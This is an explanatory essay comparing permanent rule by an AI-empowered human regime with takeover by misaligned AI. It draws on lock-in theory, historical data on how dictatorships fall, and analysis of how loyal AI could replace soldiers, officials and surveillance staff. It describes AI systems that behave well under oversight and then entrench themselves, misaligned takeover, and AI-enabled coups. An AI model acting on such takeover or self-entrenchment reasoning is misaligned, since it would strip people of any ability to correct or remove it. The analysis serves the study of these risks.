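# Permanent rule by an AI-empowered human regime compared with permanent rule by misaligned AI

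## The two outcomes and what lock-in means

Permanent rule by an AI-empowered human regime and permanent rule by misaligned AI are two ways advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could fix humanity's political future for a very long time. An AI-empowered regime is a human government, perhaps of one person, whose police, army, administration and economy run mainly on AI systems loyal to its rulers. Under misaligned AI, the AI systems themselves hold power and use it to pursue goals that no human meant them to have. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on the forum LessWrong about routes to a lasting bad outcome, covers both an AI system that behaves well under oversight and entrenches itself once it has enough autonomy, and an authoritarian state that seizes control with the help of highly capable AI.

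Many people who compare the two consider the human regime the lesser evil, more because they expect it to change or end than because they expect it to be less cruel. They point out that bad governments fall, soften, or pass to heirs with different goals, and they think a government of machines would do none of these things.

### AGI, alignment and takeover

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) use this definition in *AGI and Lock-in*, a long essay on whether institutions could last for millions of years. Their arguments do not need superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, and they think AI that falls substantially short of humans in some areas might already be enough. Cost matters as much as ability, because a ruler can do without soldiers and tax inspectors only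 if something else does their work as well and at a price the treasury can afford.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or owners intend. Finnveden and colleagues explain it partly through the kinds of errors a system makes. An aligned system can make mistakes, but it never deliberately undermines the goal it serves. For example, an aligned surveillance system might flag the wrong person, but it would not deliberately conceal a conspiracy. The goal need not be decent, so an AI system that faithfully hunts down a tyrant's critics is aligned with the tyrant.

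Under the definition above, an AI can be misaligned even when it follows its instructions, because people may not intend everything that results from the goal they set. In a clip from a Werner Herzog film that Fortune (2016) published, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, said that the biggest risk was an AI that would "follow the will of people that establish its utility function", that is, the quantity it works to maximise. He imagined a hedge fund that asks its AI only to raise the value of the portfolio, and an AI that stirs up a war to do it. The fund's owners did not intend a war, so the system is misaligned although it never disobeyed them.

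A misaligned AI takeover happens when AI systems with goals no human intended gain lasting control over the world. In a human takeover, one person or a small group uses AI to gain that control. An AI-empowered regime can grow out of a human takeover, but an existing government could also become one by automating its ministries one at a time. Such a regime need not rule the whole world.

Which outcome is possible depends largely on whether alignment works. Finnveden and colleagues argue that if people keep building more capable and more numerous AI systems without solving alignment, misaligned AI will likely end up in charge, rather than ordinary human politics continuing. A regime that runs on loyal AI requires that someone has solved alignment well enough. The technical success that prevents an AI takeover therefore also gives a would-be permanent ruler the loyal AI needed to run such a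 regime.

### The belief that only AI rule would last

The best-known statement of the belief is also Musk's. He made it in an interview for Chris Paine's documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?*, which opened in Los Angeles on 5 April 2018 (Holley 2018, *Elon Musk issues stark warning about artificial intelligence*). "At least when there's an evil dictator, that human is going to die," Musk says in the film (quoted in von Aue, *Elon Musk Warns A.I. Superintelligence Could Become "Immortal Dictators"*). An AI would not die, he adds, and people would then have "an immortal dictator from which we can never escape".

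Musk also saw a danger from humans. Live Science's *Elon Musk Worries That AI Research Will Create an 'Immortal Dictator'* quotes another remark from the film, in which he warns that a company or small group with "godlike" superintelligence could take over the world. But in his account, the AI is what would never die, not the group. Ducharme (2018), in *Elon Musk Is Railing Against AI Again*, combines the two ideas, making whoever develops the superintelligence the immortal dictator. This looks like an accident of summarizing, but it describes a case that Musk's contrast leaves out, in which the humans who own the AI also find a way to stay in power.

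His remark mentions a single cause of change, the death of the leader. People who share the belief usually have more than that in mind, and one can set out their reasoning as four premises:

1. Human regimes have always ended or changed.
2. The causes that ended or changed them would still work on a regime that rules through AI.
3. Misaligned AI in power would face no such causes.
4. When human rule changes, there is a fair chance that the change is a moral improvement.

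On this view, even a very bad human regime would be a better bet than rule by misaligned AI, because only the human regime would be temporary and open to correction.

Constant upheaval in the past is compatible with a settled future if whatever drove the upheaval goes away. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, compares history to a roulette wheel, where nobody can predict the ball's path while the wheel spins but the ball still comes to rest in one slot. Finnveden and colleagues sort the past drivers of upheaval into foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technology that favours new values, and rebellion from within, and they argue that AGI could disable all of them. If they are right, the fall of past empires, however many there were, does not show that a future regime with AGI would also fall.

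Even if a misaligned AI would never die, its rule might not be permanent. MacAskill expects that AI systems that had disempowered humanity would probably go on to build a growing civilisation of their own, and we would need some reason to think that civilisation would never change course. The claim of permanence tends to get little scrutiny, perhaps because immortality seems to settle the question.

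Change alone does not produce moral improvement. A country can replace its rulers every ten years and still go from one tyranny to the next. The argument holds only if change tends to be for the better, or at least happens often enough that a good government eventually comes to power and then lasts.

A person could give up the whole argument and still prefer the human regime because they think even bad humans care about things closer to what is worth caring about. That claim is about the two rulers' values, and whether it is true doesn't depend on whether either ruler could lose power.

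### Three accounts of lock-in

Writers on the long-term future call the kind of permanence at issue "lock-in", and they do not agree on what the word should cover.

Ord's *The precipice* (2020), a book on catastrophes that would destroy humanity's long-term potential, describes the loss of that potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures". Finnveden and colleagues quote a definition by Ord in which lock-in occurs when key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". Musk means lock-in in this sense when he says that nobody could escape.

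Finnveden and colleagues object that one has to say for whom change is impossible. This requires listing the agents in the world and the options open to each, which they find especially hard when some of the agents are AI systems built to be averse to the change. For example, an AI guard might have the key to a prison and a fixed aversion to using it. The guard is able to open the door at any time but never will, and the definition doesn't specify whether opening it counts as possible.

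They instead define lock-in by how predictable the long-run outcome is. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a given time if there is notable uncertainty about its long-run outcome before that time and far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability afterwards. The probabilities are those of an imaginary observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours but still treats the weather and the exact DNA of future people as chance. They are mainly concerned with global value lock-in. Before it, many different values might still win over powerful actors. Afterwards, all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values from outside it. This condition has to last for at least millions of years, but not for ever. They would still count a lock-in that ended after a billion years because aliens arrived.

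They admit that their test cannot tell a ruler who rashly freezes his current opinions from a society that has thought for a very long time and remains open to argument, but is unlikely to change its mind because it has already heard most of the arguments. Both are equally predictable. The difference between them is large for anyone who cares about moral correction.

MacAskill points out that the word "lock-in" suggests a state that society cannot leave, which misses cases in which people with power shape society in a certain way and keep doing so. They could change their views and alter everything; "it's just that they won't". He thinks these are some of the central cases the term should cover. He also considers defining lock-in as any state of society that persists with high probability, but finds that what counts then depends on how strictly one reads "persists". A loose reading includes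 things nobody would call lock-in, while a strict one excludes a society stuck in an endless cycle of boom and bust.

In the end he accepts Finnveden and colleagues' definition as the best he knows, though he notes that "notable" uncertainty and "significant" reduction have no sharp boundaries. He prefers to speak of persistent path-dependence, meaning effects that could easily have gone another way, last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and change how good one should expect the future to be.

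The definition of lock-in changes what a defender of human rule has to show. If lock-in means that nobody can change the regime, then a single living dictator with full control is enough to prevent it, because he could change the regime himself. If it means that the regime will almost certainly not change, then only his likely conduct matters. This second, predictive definition seems better for comparing the two outcomes, because people are no better off under a ruler who could free them if he never will.

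The choice of definition also affects when lock-in is said to happen. MacAskill describes a world government that can count on only ten years in power, uses them to secure another twenty, and uses those to secure forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". In the third year of such a government, many people might still be able to bring it down, so Ord's wording would not yet apply, though a well-informed observer might already consider its permanent rule settled. Finnveden and colleagues also allow that a group could gradually become more stable over centuries, with no single moment at which lock-in happens.

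### What exactly is permanent

Four different things can persist: a leader, a regime, a set of values and a procedure for change. People who believe human rule is impermanent often conflate them. A regime is an organisation that rules, such as a party, a dynasty or a junta, and it can outlive any number of leaders. A set of values can survive the regime that first held it. A procedure for change is a way, in law or only in practice, for people to replace the leader, the regime or the values.

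Musk's remark concerns only the leader. A dictator's death guarantees only a new leader, and whether the regime also loosens depends on who takes over. Values can also outlast the people who held them. MacAskill gives the example of the founders of the United States, who are long dead but whose liberal values have lasted more than 250 years in modified but recognisable form. If the United States won the race to superintelligence and built AI-enforced institutions on those ideas, the founders would have shaped the distant future without ruling it. MacAskill thinks the persistence of values matters much more than that of any individual or regime, and he includes values that specify how they should be revised.

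The four can also merge. In another of his examples, Stalin copies his own mind and fills the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. The leader, regime and values would then last or end together.

Moral correction depends on procedure. A society can still reform as long as there are people or rules able to change how it is governed and some real chance that they will. It can keep that capacity under a terrible leader or lose it under a mild one. Permanence is therefore not bad in itself. Finnveden and colleagues think it is plausibly good for an institution to withstand everything except a few sources of change that people endorse, such as democratic voting and moral reflection. They add that some stability may be necessary to stop bad values from ever becoming permanent.

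### Ord's kinds of permanent dystopia

Ord divides existential catastrophes into extinction, the unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a terrible form with little or no value. He then splits dystopias by how many of those living under them want them, and the EA Forum's topic page on dystopia, from the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, gives a case of each:

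- **Enforced dystopia:** some want it and impose it on the rest. Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is the fictional model, and North Korea is arguably a local one.
- **Undesired dystopia:** nobody wants it, but no one can get out alone. In an example of Scott Alexander's, everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day and must join in killing anyone who breaks either rule. Every citizen hates the arrangement and it endures.
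- **Desired dystopia:** most want it and are mistaken. Nick Bostrom's case is a brilliant technological society that has handed everything over to digital minds which, as it turns out, are not conscious, so that nobody is left whose welfare matters.

An AI-empowered regime would probably be an enforced dystopia at first, but MacAskill doubts that it would remain one. Once rulers can design future beings, most of them AI, they can choose citizens who approve of the regime, and a government that knows its subjects will never rebel has no need to watch them. The dystopia would then be desired rather than enforced, with no dissidents waiting for the ruler to die. I find this version more worrying for the four-premise argument, because the usual picture of reform assumes that someone still wants it.

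Rule by misaligned AI fits the scheme less neatly. Human survivors would live in an enforced dystopia. If there were no survivors, the classification would depend on whether the AI systems count among those living under the arrangement, and on whether they are conscious. Undesired dystopias belong to neither outcome, because nobody rules in them. According to the EA Forum page, the label also depends on one's moral theory. A classical utilitarian, who wants as much wellbeing as possible, might apply it to a world that gave everyone the life of today's most privileged people but never got any better.

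### Three test cases

Ord treats extinction as the easy case, since nobody would remain who could change anything. Finnveden and colleagues also list it as a lock-in event, but it is not a value lock-in, because they count even permanent value lock-in as lasting only until the civilisation ends. MacAskill offers two rough personal guesses about what would follow. If humans died out and most other mammals did not, he thinks it more than 50% likely that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation. If nothing on Earth did so, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe at around 50%. On his view, extinction mainly decides who occupies this part of the universe, so even this standard example of a permanent event locks in less than it seems to.

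Accounts of lock-in treat a world dictator who remains free to change his mind differently. Change is almost impossible for his subjects but easy for him, so whether the case meets Ord's definition depends on whose options matter. Finnveden and colleagues would ask how likely he is to change, and how far. MacAskill says such a dictatorship need not settle the future, since the dictator might later cede power or reflect at length on his values. MacAskill still considers it clearly path-dependent, because dictators tend to want to keep what they have and never need to hear an opposing view.

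The remaining case is a constitution that AI systems enforce and voters can amend. In MacAskill's description of the enforcement, a dominant power builds an AGI whose goal is to uphold the constitution, gives it command over police and military machines, and keeps copies of the original to check later versions against. If the constitution includes an amendment clause, the amendment procedure is about as permanent as anything could be, but the laws and values it produces can still change. Whether the constitution is locked in therefore depends on whether the question is about the procedure or its results.

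The distinction between cannot and will not applies even here. If parents or the state can choose the moral views of the next generation, as MacAskill fears they might, the amendment clause could remain in place for a million years without anyone wanting to use it.

### Everything but those people's decisions

A phrase from Finnveden and colleagues distinguishes these cases better than the word "permanent" does. An institution whose values could change only through certain people's decisions would be "stable in the face of everything but those people's decisions".

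Voters can change an amendable constitution, but only the dictator can change a secure dictatorship. Under misaligned AI, nothing could change the regime except, possibly, the decisions of the AI systems in charge. Past regimes mostly ended for reasons other than the ruler's own wishes, such as invasion, mutiny or the ruler's death. If an AI-empowered human regime managed to prevent all of these, only the ruler's own choice could change it, just as only the AI's own choice could change its rule. The comparison would then depend on how likely each ruler is to change course and whether the change would be for the better. Human rule's advantage would be much narrower than the four premises imply, although it could still be real.

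How long a human regime stays open to change depends partly on its ruler. Finnveden and colleagues think it possible that almost no humans would build an ultra-stable institution around a goal they could not later revise. If so, the founders could still change the regime for as long as they were alive and in charge. MacAskill describes how they might give up that ability on purpose. People who can edit their own beliefs could choose, as a religious zealot might, to become certain of their creed whatever evidence came later. A founder could also die and leave AI systems to carry out his last instructions. No one's decisions, including the founder's own, could then change the regime, and in that respect it would be no different from rule by misaligned AI.

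## How human regimes have ended, and what permanence would require

The belief that human regimes always end or change rests on a historical record that political scientists have counted in some detail, at least for the decades since 1945. Finnveden and colleagues' list of four causes of upheaval can be used to sort that record, although they wrote it for the governments of sovereign states and warn that the categories overlap and may be incomplete. The causes also have different effects. An assassin removes a ruler and an invading army usually removes the whole regime, while a new technology may leave both in place but change what the next generation believes.

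### Foreign intervention

Hitler meant his Reich to last a thousand years, but it fell after twelve, when Germany lost the Second World War. The Aztec empire had stood for about a century when Spanish conquistadors and their native allies invaded it. Military defeat also ended the regimes of Mussolini's Italy, imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge, who murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's people in four years, according to *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours of the danger that a totalitarian regime might one day last for millennia.

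Foreign armies have removed few ordinary dictators. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, the political scientist Svolik studied all 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power by nonconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, a count that excludes natural deaths and regular procedures such as elections, votes of a ruling body and hereditary succession. He could establish how 303 of them fell, and only 16 of those, or 5%, fell to foreign intervention. His data start too late to include the defeat of the Axis powers, and expansionist totalitarian states probably attract more invasions than typical dictatorships do.

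Outsiders can also unsettle a regime without invading it. Japan almost completely suppressed the use of guns during its long isolation, until the visit of a US fleet in 1853 gave its government a reason to rearm. In a 2008 chapter on totalitarianism that Finnveden and colleagues draw on, the economist Bryan Caplan argues that members of the Soviet Communist Party lost faith in their system because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier.

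A world government would have no foreign enemies. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill describes a less demanding way for regimes to be safe from foreign attack. If defending territory became much easier than attacking it, and stayed that way, each regime could keep its territory indefinitely without conquering anyone. Castles and trench warfare gave defenders this kind of advantage only temporarily, but he thinks advanced technology could make it last.

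### Ageing and death

Dictators rarely prepare for their own deaths, because a named successor can become a rival. The Egyptian president Hosni Mubarak wanted his son to succeed him, and many observers think this set off the elite unrest that helped bring him down in 2011. In 2019 Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan handed the presidency to a successor he had chosen, but kept control of the security council. In January 2022 the successor used a wave of protests to push him out. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) discuss both cases in *After Putin*, which examines what usually happens after a long-serving autocrat leaves power.

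Regimes usually survive when such a ruler dies of natural causes. The same two political scientists had earlier studied all 79 autocrats who died in office this way between 1946 and 2012, and they summarise the results in Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?*. The same group was still in power under the same rules one year after the death in 87% of cases, and five years after in 76%. When leaders left in other ways, such as coups, revolts or term limits, the regime survived one year in 43% of cases and five years in 32%. Coups occurred in the year of the death in 6% of cases, compared with 32% when a leader left by another route.

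Frantz and Kendall-Taylor attribute this to the interests of those who chose to support the dictator to the end. Infighting would endanger their privileges, so they rally round a new leader. In Uzbekistan in 2016, power passed smoothly from Islam Karimov to his prime minister, although the constitution assigned it to the chairman of the Senate.

The comparison with other exits doesn't show that a leader's death steadies a regime, because coups and revolts happen when a regime is already in trouble, while a ruler who dies naturally in office has usually kept his supporters for a long time (16 years on average, against seven for the others). The figures do show that a leader's death rarely brings down a regime by itself. The danger is greatest where one man has gutted the party and the army. When the leader died, 22% of highly personalised dictatorships collapsed, against 6% of those with stronger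 institutions.

Caplan's view appears to contradict all this. According to Finnveden and colleagues, he considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and China. A 2005 preview of his chapter, published on the economics website Econlib, describes both cases. After Stalin died, the Soviet Union greatly reduced its internal killing. After Mao died, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume relatively normal lives and began to move towards a market economy.

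The two sides disagree mostly because they measure different things. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor ask whether the same group still rules, and by that test the Communist Party stayed in power after both deaths. Caplan asks how the government treats people, which changed enormously. The result also depends on the length of the follow-up. Mikhail Gorbachev took over in 1985 when his predecessor died, and the Soviet party lost power in 1991, so that succession would count as survival in a five-year follow-up.

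Later data give Caplan some support. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz find that repression tends to ease in the five years after an autocrat leaves, most of all after a personalist leader who ruled for twenty years or more. But they suggest that this may be a return to normal, because repression tends to rise towards the end of a long reign. Stalin and Mao were so extreme that almost any successor would have been milder. Later Soviet leaders did not always liberalise either, as Brezhnev reversed Khrushchev's liberalisation before Gorbachev liberalised again.

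Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, found a similar effect on economic growth, using deaths in office as a natural experiment. A leader's heart attack doesn't usually depend on how the economy is doing, so if growth shifts after one, the change of leader is the likely cause. Their data covered 1,108 leaders from 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. Of these, 65 died in office of natural causes and 12 in accidents, according to Kellogg Insight's article on the research, also titled *Do Leaders Matter?*. Growth shifted after these deaths, most strongly in autocracies, where leaders face fewer constraints. With only 77 deaths, the contrast between autocracies and democracies is less secure than the basic finding. Growth is also a poor measure of freedom. Still, the result fits Caplan's view that policy can change a lot while the regime stays the same.

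### Technological and social change

Finnveden and colleagues describe two ways a technology can change which values and ideas spread. It can give an advantage to people with certain values, who gain influence and whom others then copy. Agriculture, for example, brought people together in larger groups, which favoured hierarchical government and probably made people more accepting of hierarchy. A technology can also change how people communicate and therefore which ideas reach them, as when the printing press helped Protestantism to grow.

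Svolik's count includes neither kind of change, since new technology weakens a ruler slowly and partly through the other causes, for example by making it easier for opponents to organise. Technology can also help the ruler. Soon after invading Ukraine in 2022, the Russian government banned Twitter and Facebook. It had already spent years making it harder for a protest movement to form.

Finnveden and colleagues expect this source of change to end once a civilisation has invented all possible major technologies. They think it could stop mattering much earlier if one coalition already dominates and can build as many loyal AI systems as it wants, because no invention would then favour a powerless faction's values strongly enough for that faction to overpower the rulers. This seems right about contests between groups, but it is less convincing about a ruling group that adopts a new idea itself,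 which is also part of what happened with farming and printing.

### Internal rebellion

Insiders have been by far the greatest danger to dictators. In Svolik's count, people from the leader's inner circle, government or security forces removed 205 of the 303 leaders, or 68%. He calls all of these coups, whether or not soldiers took part. Popular uprisings removed 32 leaders, another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise, and assassins killed 20.

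Many of these coups replaced the leader but not the regime, as when Brezhnev replaced Khrushchev in 1964. Even successful uprisings have often depended on insiders. In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu called a rally in Bucharest, and the crowd of about 100,000 turned against him. He offered higher salaries, then ordered the security forces to clear the crowd. Protests spread across the country, and the army refused to keep using force. He was arrested within three days, and soldiers executed him and his wife after a summary military trial.

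Finnveden and colleagues distinguish rebellions that a state's essential supporters start or allow from rebellions that could succeed even if those supporters stayed loyal. Romania's was the first kind, because the army allowed it. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz describe leaders whose forces obeyed orders to fire on protesters, including Karimov in 2005 and Lansana Conté of Guinea in 2007, who both ruled until they died. Elite agreement on using repression was the main thing such cases had in common. Replacing soldiers and police with loyal AI would make that agreement unnecessary.

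A few rulers made themselves safe from insiders without any such technology. Svolik calls them established autocrats, men who had taken so much power from their allies that the allies could no longer credibly threaten them. He thinks they are rare because allies usually rebel before a ruler becomes that powerful. Established autocrats generally lose power to something other than their allies. A foreign occupier removed Saddam Hussein, a popular uprising removed Muammar Gaddafi, and Stalin died of a stroke. By the 1940s, Stalin had therefore already escaped the most common cause of a dictator's fall, removal by insiders, and the main remaining threats to his rule were his own health and forces outside the regime.

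### How often the fall of an autocracy brings improvement

A regime can end without anyone becoming freer. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, recorded 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. They define a regime by the formal and informal rules that determine which group leaders come from and who influences policy, so they can distinguish a change of leader from a change of regime, and both from democratisation. About 45% of leadership changes ended the regime. More than half of the regimes that broke down gave way to another autocracy, so fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy.

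Iran is an example of one autocracy replacing another. The monarchy passed from Reza Shah Pahlavi to his son and ended in the revolution of 1979. The clerics who took over arrested most of the old elite still in the country and built their own autocracy, which outlived its founder, Ruhollah Khomeini. A measure that records only whether a country is democratic would show no change in 1979.

Regime breakdown has led to democracy more often since the end of the Cold War. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz give figures for 1992 to 2019, excluding monarchies. Within a year of the exit of a leader who had ruled for twenty years or more, the same regime was still in place in 45% of cases, a new autocracy had replaced it in 31%, and democracy had followed in 24%. Of the regimes that fell, about 56% were succeeded by another autocracy. The chance of democracy was 48% for shorter-serving leaders and 8% for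 personalist leaders who were at least 65 and had ruled for twenty years or more, though that last group must be small. The results were similar after five years. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz argue that long-serving rulers destroy the parties, courts and civic groups that a democracy would need.

Death in office, the exit that Musk had in mind, is the least likely to lead to democracy. If 87% of the regimes in the study of 79 deaths survived the first year, about ten fell. Of those that fell, 70% became new autocracies, so roughly three of the 79 deaths led to democracy within a year. The same calculation for other kinds of exit gives about one in four. Some of the other 76 deaths still brought milder rule, as Stalin's did, so counting only transitions to democracy understates the improvement.

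### The arithmetic of yearly risk

How long a regime is likely to last depends on the probability that it loses power in a given year. If that probability is a constant *p*, the chance of lasting *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Geddes and colleagues put the yearly failure rate at about 2% for monarchies, the most durable kind of regime, and about 13% for military regimes. The table applies the formula to these rates and some lower ones.

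| Yearly risk of ending | Even chance of lasting | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% (military regimes) | 5 years | less than 1 in a million | effectively none |
| 2% (monarchies) | 34 years | 13% | less than 2 in a billion |
| 1% | 69 years | 37% | about 0.004% |
| 0.1% | about 690 years | 90% | 37% |
| 0.00007% | about a million years | 99.99% | 99.9% |

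A regime with a 1% risk of falling each year has a better than one-in-three chance of lasting a century and about a one-in-23,000 chance of lasting a millennium. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need a yearly risk of about 7 in 10 million, nearly 30,000 times lower than that of the monarchies. A permanent regime would have to remove almost every cause of its own fall, including the rare ones, so even a large improvement on the best regimes of the past would not be enough.

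Forecasts of lasting tyranny already assume that such a regime would be much less likely to end in any given year than past regimes were. 80,000 Hours reports that Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand. Even if one such government were certain to arise, a 5% chance of lasting that long implies a yearly risk of ending of about 0.3%, roughly a seventh of the rate for monarchies. 80,000 Hours' own rough estimate of the chance of stable totalitarianism over the next century is below 1%. That estimate assumes that a dictator who tries to lock in his rule, in a world where the technology permits it, succeeds about one time in twenty. 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain about these numbers.

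The formula assumes a constant risk, but real risks change. Long-serving dictators lose power to their inner circle less often, and Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that those who had reached the age of 65 and twenty years in office ruled for a median of 30 years. Some of this pattern arises because weaker rulers drop out early, not because the survivors become safer. If half of a group of regimes face a yearly risk of 20% and the other half a risk of 1%, the average risk starts at 10.5%. After twenty years nearly all the fragile regimes are gone and the average has fallen to about 1.3%, although no single regime has become safer.

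### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime can become permanent without being safe for a million years from the start. The arithmetic above doesn't apply if the regime's yearly risk of ending keeps falling fast enough, as in MacAskill's lock-in escape velocity, where each period in power helps the regime secure a longer one.

MacAskill attaches no probabilities to the spells, so the numbers here are only illustrative. If each spell is twice as long as the one before, starting at ten years, seventeen spells add up to about 1.3 million years. If the regime has a 5% chance of falling during each spell, its chance of surviving all seventeen is 0.95¹⁷, or about 42%. In the first spell, the yearly risk is about 0.5%, which is low by historical standards but not far-fetched. In the seventeenth, the same 5% is spread over more than 650,000 years.

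On these assumptions the regime still falls in the end, because it runs a fresh 5% risk in every spell. Its chance of survival shrinks very slowly, to about 25% after a billion years. For a real chance of never falling, the risks have to add up to a finite total. Suppose the risk starts at 10% and halves with each spell. The risks then sum to 20%, and the chance of never losing power is about 81%. More than three-quarters of the danger comes in the first two spells, which last thirty years together, so if such a process began, other people's chance to stop it would come mainly at the very beginning.

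Finnveden and colleagues give reasons why a regime might get through these early years more easily than one would expect. At the start, it need not have spent all the resources that stability requires, acquired all the necessary technology, or even decided what it wants to make permanent. A group could first make itself secure for a few decades and settle its aims later. MacAskill adds that at the end of each such period, the rulers have the same reasons to extend their power as they had at the beginning.

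Something similar already happens on a small scale with term limits. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz identified thirteen authoritarian leaders who extended their term limits between 1992 and 2009. Twelve stayed at least a decade longer or died in office. The thirteenth, Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali of Tunisia, lost power in a revolt seven years after his extension. But leaders who win an extension were probably strong to begin with. Of the leaders who reached the end of their last permitted term between 1975 and 2018, about a third tried to get around the limit, and about half of those failed.

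There is also evidence that long rule creates its own risks. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz observe that long-serving personalist leaders surround themselves with people who agree with them, lose touch with the public and make mistakes, and that after decades in office they have few tools left except repression. If so, a ruler's second spell in power could be riskier for them than the first. Past rulers wanted to stay in power as much as any future ruler will, but none could keep lengthening their spells in power, because they aged, their information got worse and foreign rivals remained. Whether an AI-empowered regime would do better depends on whether AI removes those obstacles.

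The turnover of regimes is less of a safeguard against permanent rule than it appears. Finnveden and colleagues point out that if a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. If each new regime had a 1% chance of becoming permanent, there would be about a 63% chance that one of the first hundred would do so. The regimes that Geddes and colleagues recorded lasted about fourteen years on average, and at that rate a hundred regimes would take some 1,400 years. The regime that finally lasted could be good or terrible, regardless of how many had fallen before it.

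## Rule enforced by loyal AI systems

### Why rulers have needed other people

Insiders can remove a dictator because he cannot rule without them. He needs soldiers and police to use force, officials to carry out his decisions, and workers to produce the wealth that pays for both. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that this dependence spreads power through a society, even under a dictatorship. They start from this point to examine how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize a state.

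By November 1989, the East German government still had all its weapons but could no longer count on anyone to use them. On 9 October, about 70,000 people had marched through Leipzig, where the government had assembled thousands of armed police, soldiers and militiamen. No clear order to shoot came from Berlin, and the local commanders kept their men out of the way. A month later, a party spokesman announced prematurely that citizens could travel abroad at once. Crowds gathered at the Berlin Wall, and Harald Jäger, the officer in charge of one crossing, opened the gate on his own authority.

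Officials and workers can refuse too. In March 1920 the German politician Wolfgang Kapp and a force of rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared a new government. Civil servants ignored its orders, a general strike shut down the city, and Kapp gave up within a week. In Iran, strikes by oil workers in late 1978 cut off much of the state's income shortly before the Shah fled.

Soldiers often do fire on crowds, so protesters can't depend on them to refuse. Rulers can also bring in men who have few ties to the protesters. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes how Iran's government used live ammunition and foreign Shia militias to survive the uprising of January 2026, when millions of people protested across all 31 provinces. The death toll may have exceeded 30,000. Robots would have even fewer ties to the population than foreign militiamen do, and if they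 were reliably loyal, the ruler could count on them to shoot.

### The dictator's dilemma

Fear protects a ruler, but people who might go to prison for complaining stay quiet, so he cannot tell loyal citizens from frightened ones. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma. Ceauşescu, for example, himself called the rally that turned against him. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, a 2023 post on the blog Crooked Timber, uses the dilemma to explain why authoritarian governments set up petition systems and quietly run opinion polls that only officials may read.

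Officials also distort the information that reaches leaders. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that leaders who demand stability tend to get reports that omit incidents, while leaders who demand vigilance get reports that exaggerate threats. Companies that sell surveillance technology have a motive to overstate how well it works.

AI seems to let a regime learn about people without asking them what they think, because cameras, phones and payment records show what they do. It might also let a government rely less on human agents whose interests differ from its own, as Molly Roberts, a political scientist who studies Chinese censorship, suggests in an interview with Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* Feldstein, in *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Repression*, counts this among the three main advantages of AI for autocrats, along with cheaper surveillance and effectiveness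 against challengers from outside the regime.

But Yang argues in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that repression also spoils the data AI learns from. When citizens censor themselves or write in code, the training data contain few examples of real dissent. An earlier version of his abstract, in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), describes an experiment and a dataset on Chinese censorship in which AI became less accurate as past censorship and repression increased. Roberts adds that this could hurt a government most in a crisis, when people suddenly say things missing from the training data.

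Law (2026), a former Hong Kong legislator and democracy activist, explains in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* that posts from X or Facebook are of limited use for training Chinese censorship AI, because political talk on Western platforms differs sharply from the puns and coded phrases on Chinese ones. Law also reports that AI tools do the first scan, while human reviewers still decide the ambiguous cases.

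This objection is strong against software that learns to classify posts from labelled examples, but it would be weaker against AGI. A human censor can work out that a blank sheet of paper is a protest without seeing labelled examples. A system that matched humans at every task could do the same for every citizen at once. It still couldn't detect a grievance that nobody expresses in any form. But hidden grievances endanger a ruler only if the people who hold them can eventually act against him, which depends on whether he still needs those people.

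### How AI could replace each group

Automating the army and police would remove the kind of refusal most dangerous to a ruler. Truex quotes an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, which says that present autocracies need people to carry out their orders and that "humans often have limits in how inhumane they are willing to be". Forethought expects military competition to push states into replacing soldiers with autonomous weapons and robots, even though this makes coups easier. A ruler might need only a modest robot force that obeys him and that human soldiers cannot defeat, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening.

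Watching a whole population used to take an enormous staff. In 1989 the East German secret police employed about 91,000 people and ran well over 100,000 informers in a country of 16 million. AI could transcribe and summarise every call and message and recognise faces on every street. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (Barez, Friend and colleagues, 2025) lists four features that AI systems for surveillance and information control already share: they take in huge amounts of data, reach conclusions by steps that people cannot inspect, make decisions automatically, and have no human in the loop. Removing people from the process removes the chance that one of them will lose a file or warn a friend.

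AI officials would carry out instructions that human officials might delay, soften or leak. Forethought notes that governments often have legal powers they don't fully use because they lack staff. With cheap AI labour, a ruler could go through every opponent's taxes, permits and past statements without passing a new law. Replacing human officials would matter most in bodies that check the executive, such as electoral commissions. AI officials loyal to the ruler rather than to a ministry would also have no reason to hide bad news from him.

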